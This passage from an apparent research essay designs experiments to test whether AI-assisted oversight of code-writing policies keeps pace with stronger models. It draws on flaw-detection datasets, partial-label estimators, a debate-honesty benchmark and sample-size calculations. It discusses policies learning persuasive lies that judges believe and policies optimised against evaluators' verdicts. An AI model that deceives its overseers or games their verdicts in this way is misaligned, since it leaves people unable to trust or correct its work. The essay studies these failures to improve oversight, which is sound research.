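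The DeepMind trial is a partial precedent, because it scored people separately on the sentences the assistant got right and those it got wrong. But the researchers sorted sentences by the assistant's final verdict, and they point out that its evidence may have been sound even when the verdict was wrong. Altering critiques at random avoids this ambiguity, because some evaluators can see a program with a good critique while others see the same program with a bad one.

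### Flaws that experts have marked

Experimenters need to know which outputs are flawed, and the simplest way to ensure this is to plant the flaws. *FindTheFlaws* provides five datasets, some with planted errors and some with errors that models made themselves.

| Collection | Where the flaws came from | Reliable samples |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial MedQA (medicine) | GPT-4's own answers to exam questions, reviewed by clinicians | 222 |
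| GPQA Diamond Plus (graduate science) | Misleading solutions drafted by GPT-4, most of them revised by experts | 382 |
| Modified TheoremQA (mathematics and related subjects) | Errors inserted by GPT-4 and checked by the researchers | 190 |
| Python650 (programming) | Bugs inserted by GPT-4, with arguments for and against each program | 1,266 |
| CELS (law, surgery and Lojban) | GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's own arguments, marked sentence by sentence | 372 |

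For the science questions, the researchers asked 20 experts, 17 of whom had a doctorate in a relevant field, to make errors subtle enough to fool a non-expert with time to search the internet. The experts also had to make clear which step contained the first error, so that a researcher could check whether a reviewer had found it.

*FindTheFlaws* scores two abilities, judging whether a solution is flawed and identifying the flaw. On the science questions, GPT-4o judged solutions about as well as Claude Opus 4 but was worse at identifying errors. The hardest items were arguments that reached the right verdict about a program for the wrong reasons. The best model identified the problem in 40 per cent of them and a human expert in 26 per cent, though the low human score may partly reflect disagreement about what counts as the main problem.

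Evaluators in the experiment should have to name the flaw when they reject a program. A growing share of rejections for the wrong reason would be an early warning that oversight is stalling, since evaluators who reject programs because they look suspicious will fail once the policy learns to make its programs look better.

The datasets alone aren't enough to show whether oversight scales. They don't include trials of people with and without AI help, and the flaws they contain come from older models or from experts imitating those models. By 2025, the best models matched or beat the researchers' conservative estimates of expert performance on most of the datasets, so a study of current models would need harder material.

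Harder material also makes the labels less certain. The extended version of *FindTheFlaws* reports that clinicians spent a median of 29 minutes on each medical question. On 97 of 319 questions, neither of the two clinicians chose the official answer, and the researchers marked those questions as unreliable.

Labelling errors can make oversight appear to stall when it hasn't. Suppose evaluators approve 90 per cent of sound programs and 20 per cent of flawed ones in every generation. If 2 per cent of the programs labelled "flawed" in the first generation are actually sound, the measured false acceptance rate is 21.4 per cent. If that share grows to 10 per cent by the third generation, because experts find those programs harder to assess, the measured rate rises to 27 per cent even though the evaluators are no worse.

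### Answers that arrive later, or in pieces

Sandwiching relies on experts who already know the answers. Experiments can avoid this limit by using questions whose answers arrive later. For example, a policy might predict whether a new compound will dissolve in water, and a laboratory could test the compound after evaluators have recorded their verdicts. The experimenter has to make sure that the answer isn't in any of the models' training data.

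Questions about chance events are less suitable. A well-reasoned forecast that gives an event a 70 per cent chance will look wrong three times in ten. The outcome also shows only whether the conclusion was right, so a bad argument for a true conclusion would count as sound. And if the outcome takes two years, developers may have replaced all the policies in the experiment by then.

*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) uses partial answers from several specialists instead. A cardiologist who can't diagnose a patient may still be able to rule out heart disease. For each multiple-choice question, the experimenter picks one option at random and asks a specialist in that option's field whether it is correct. The specialist's reply either confirms the answer or rules out one option.

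Let K be the number of options and q̂ the share of ruled-out options that the policy avoided choosing. The policy's accuracy is then estimated as

Â = (K − 1)q̂ − (K − 2)

Suppose each of 300 cases has four possible diagnoses, and specialists have ruled one out in each case. The policy chose the ruled-out diagnosis in 30 of them. Because specialists were picked at random, a wrong diagnosis has a one-in-three chance of being the one ruled out, so the policy probably made about 90 mistakes. Its estimated accuracy is therefore 70 per cent, which matches the formula: 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7.

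Each rejection carries less information than a full answer. To match the precision of one full answer at accuracy A, the experimenter needs

1 + (K − 2)/A

rejections, or about 3.9 in this example. With 16 options and a policy that is right 20 per cent of the time, the number is 71.

On a set of graduate-level science questions, Yin and colleagues estimated a small OpenAI model's accuracy from 120 rejections. The estimates averaged 59.2 per cent, close to the 59.5 per cent they measured using all the answers. But a single estimate had a standard deviation of 9.4 points, about twice that of an estimate from 120 full answers. The researchers also generated the specialists' responses from the known answers, so they haven't shown how accurately real specialists would respond.

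The estimate depends on how often specialists make mistakes. If specialists in the four-diagnosis example failed to recognise a disease in their own field one time in ten, the estimate would fall from 70 to 64 per cent. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that real specialists may be biased or unsure, or have overlapping fields, and suggest extending the method to allow for this.

The estimator gives a policy's overall accuracy but doesn't show which answers are wrong. An experimenter could still use it to estimate the false acceptance rate by applying it separately to the answers evaluators approved and those they rejected. Suppose evaluators approve 800 of 1,000 answers and reject 200, and the estimated accuracy is 90 per cent for the approved answers and 40 per cent for the rejected ones. Then about 80 approved answers and 120 rejected answers are wrong, so evaluators accepted about 80 of the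 200 wrong answers, or 40 per cent. The method works only for multiple-choice questions, but these can include questions that no single expert could answer.

### Whether honesty pays

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that the judge's accuracy is the wrong thing to measure. A judge who accepted whatever answer an AI system chose would score well on easy questions, because current models usually get them right.

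Their alternative, the agent score difference, measures how much more an AI system gains by arguing for the truth:

agent score difference = log p(true) − log p(false)

p(true) is the probability the judge gives the true answer after the system has argued for it, and p(false) is the probability the judge gives the false answer after the system has argued for that one in a separate run. If the two are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference between their natural logarithms is about 0.29. A judge who believes every argument gives 1 in both cases, so the difference is zero and the system has no incentive to be honest.

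They also score how persuasive each system is on average, whichever side it takes. If the agent score difference rises with persuasiveness, stronger systems have more to gain from honesty. In a small demonstration with 100 school mathematics problems, GPT-4o-mini judged five systems built from three models, two of them tested with and without a calculator. Four forms of debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42 on a version of the agent score difference with a maximum of 2, compared with 1.24 for the judge alone and between 0.28 and 0.37 for consultancy. More persuasive systems had a larger incentive to be honest in all four forms of debate.

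Debate's lead over the unaided judge was modest, and the test involved no people. The models lied because they were told to, which may not resemble how a policy lies after being rewarded for it. The measure is also an average. A policy may usually do better by telling the truth but still find a few lies that the judge almost always believes, and training could then favour those lies. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest measuring the worst case as well. Training the copy on evaluators' verdicts would directly test whether such lies emerge.

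### How many judgments it takes

Suppose assisted evaluators approve 20 per cent of the first policy's flawed programs and 30 per cent of the third's. A small trial could easily miss this difference. *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research* gives a standard formula for comparing two groups, which for two proportions p₁ and p₂ becomes

n = (1.96 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

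where n is the number of flawed programs in each cell (one combination of policy, evaluators and help). The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5 per cent significance level and 0.842 to 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The result is

7.85 × (0.16 + 0.21) / 0.01 ≈ 290

A slightly different formula in *Statistical primer* gives about 293.

Comparing the assisted and unaided slopes takes more data because it involves four cells: the first and third policies, each with and without help. Suppose false acceptance rises from 20 to 40 per cent without help and from 20 to 30 per cent with it. The slopes differ by ten points, but random error from all four cells affects that difference. The bracket in the formula now needs four terms:

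7.85 × (0.16 + 0.24 + 0.16 + 0.21) / 0.01 ≈ 600

That is 600 flawed programs per cell, or 2,400 in total, about four times the 580 needed to compare two cells. *Urgently seeking efficiency and sustainability of clinical trials in global health* reports that medical trials designed to detect such interactions often need about four times the sample of a two-group trial.

Whether two slopes differ can also depend on the scale. Suppose false acceptance rises from 40 to 60 per cent without help and from 10 to 20 per cent with it. In percentage points, help has halved the rise. But the odds of approving a flawed program have grown by a factor of 2.25 in both cases, so on that scale help has not changed the trend. *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?* warns that, for this kind of reason, researchers often can't interpret an interaction that is smaller than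 the main effects.

The test of scaling is whether the assisted rate rises, which takes two cells to check and doesn't require comparing slopes. The unaided cells are used to confirm that the work became harder to judge.

Showing that the assisted rate stays level is harder than detecting a ten-point rise, because failing to find a significant rise may only mean that the trial was too small. If the true rate stays at 20 per cent, the experimenter needs about 1,000 flawed programs per cell for an 80 per cent chance of ruling out a rise of five points or more. If the true rise is ten points, the experimenter needs almost 1,200 per cell to show that it exceeds five.

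These figures assume independent judgments, but an evaluator who is lenient about one program will tend to be lenient about others. If each person reviews 20 flawed programs and the correlation between one person's verdicts is 0.05, the required number of judgments nearly doubles. The analysis should allow for differences between evaluators and between programs. Mixed-effects models, a type of regression, can do this, and *Human-AI Complementarity* used them to allow for differences between examples.

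Three policies, two groups of evaluators and three kinds of help (none, the matching critic and the older critic) make 18 cells. The main test uses the four cells in which both groups review the first and third policies with the matching critic, and each of these needs 1,200 flawed programs. The other 14 need 290 each, for a total of 8,860 flawed programs. Setting the pass mark may take as many sound programs again.

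McAleese and colleagues' contractors took 50 minutes per program, so these 17,720 reviews would take them almost 15,000 hours. DeepMind's raters checked about 13 sentences an hour, so checking 17,720 sentences would take them about 1,400 hours. Researchers can therefore collect far more judgments in the same time if the tasks are short, but the work that is hardest to oversee is rarely short.

### Deciding in advance what would count

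Researchers should publish the criteria before they see the results, because criteria chosen afterwards can make almost any pattern look encouraging. The main measure would be false acceptance with the matching critic, at a pass mark that lets through 90 per cent of sound programs. It matters more than false rejection because, as Elasky and colleagues point out, approving a flawed answer trains the policy to treat the flaw as acceptable, whereas rejecting a good answer only withholds a reward.

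One possible rule would set the limit at a five-point rise between the first and third policies. Help would count as scaling if the whole 95 per cent confidence interval for the rise is below that limit, and as stalling if the whole interval is above it. Otherwise the result would be undecided. With 1,200 flawed programs per cell, the rule would work as follows.

| Assisted false acceptance, first and third policies | 95% confidence interval for the rise | Verdict |
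|---|---|---|
| 20% and 21% | −2.2 to 4.2 points | Scaling |
| 20% and 26% | 2.6 to 9.4 points | Undecided |
| 20% and 30% | 6.6 to 13.4 points | Stalling |

With 290 programs per cell, the interval in the first row would run from −5.6 to 7.6 points, and the verdict would be undecided. The five-point limit is a matter of judgment. Software that controls a medical device might need a one-point limit, which would require 25 times as many programs.

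To count as scaling, the result should also show the false acceptance rate without AI assistance rising by at least 20 percentage points. If that rate barely rises, the third policy's flaws weren't much harder to catch, so a steady rate with assistance is little evidence of scaling.

With the invented solve rates, the gaps range from 10 to 50 points for specialists and from 30 to 70 for novices. If help scales for specialists but stalls for novices, it may stop working somewhere above 50 points. The experimenter could test this by checking whether the novices' false acceptance rises mainly between the second and third policies.

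The results for the trained copies should be judged separately. Suppose assistance scales across the three original policies, but false acceptance rises by more than five points for the copy trained on verdicts and not for the copy trained on correctness. Assistance would then hold up as policies become more capable, but not when a policy is optimised against the verdicts. A company could use the critic to review finished work, but shouldn't train the policy on the resulting verdicts.

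### Gaps larger than any tested

The third policy can be no stronger than the best one available when the experiment runs, but developers need to know about later ones. If the false acceptance rates over three generations were 10, 11 and 12 per cent, the next could be 13 per cent, or it could be 40 if the next critic's explanations are the first that evaluators can't follow.

More data from the same capability range wouldn't settle the question. Engels and colleagues, for example, included a plateau in a fitted skill curve only when the data supported one, so their curves couldn't show a plateau that begins just above the strongest model tested. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues also caution that the trend they found in debate isn't guaranteed to hold for superhuman systems.

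Researchers can at least test their extrapolations one step at a time. They could use results from the first two policies to predict the assisted false acceptance rate for the third, publish the prediction, and then run the third policy's trials. Several correct predictions in a row would justify more confidence about the next generation, though not about policies five generations away.

Experimenters could also use novices reviewing today's best policy as a stand-in for specialists reviewing a future one. This widens the gap without waiting for a stronger policy, but it assumes that the two situations are alike. Specialists have already overcome the difficulties a novice faces, and a critic can draw on textbooks and worked examples that explain them. No such material would exist for specialists reviewing a policy beyond all human expertise, and without a formal proof or a later result, experimenters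 could not tell which of the specialists' approvals were mistakes.
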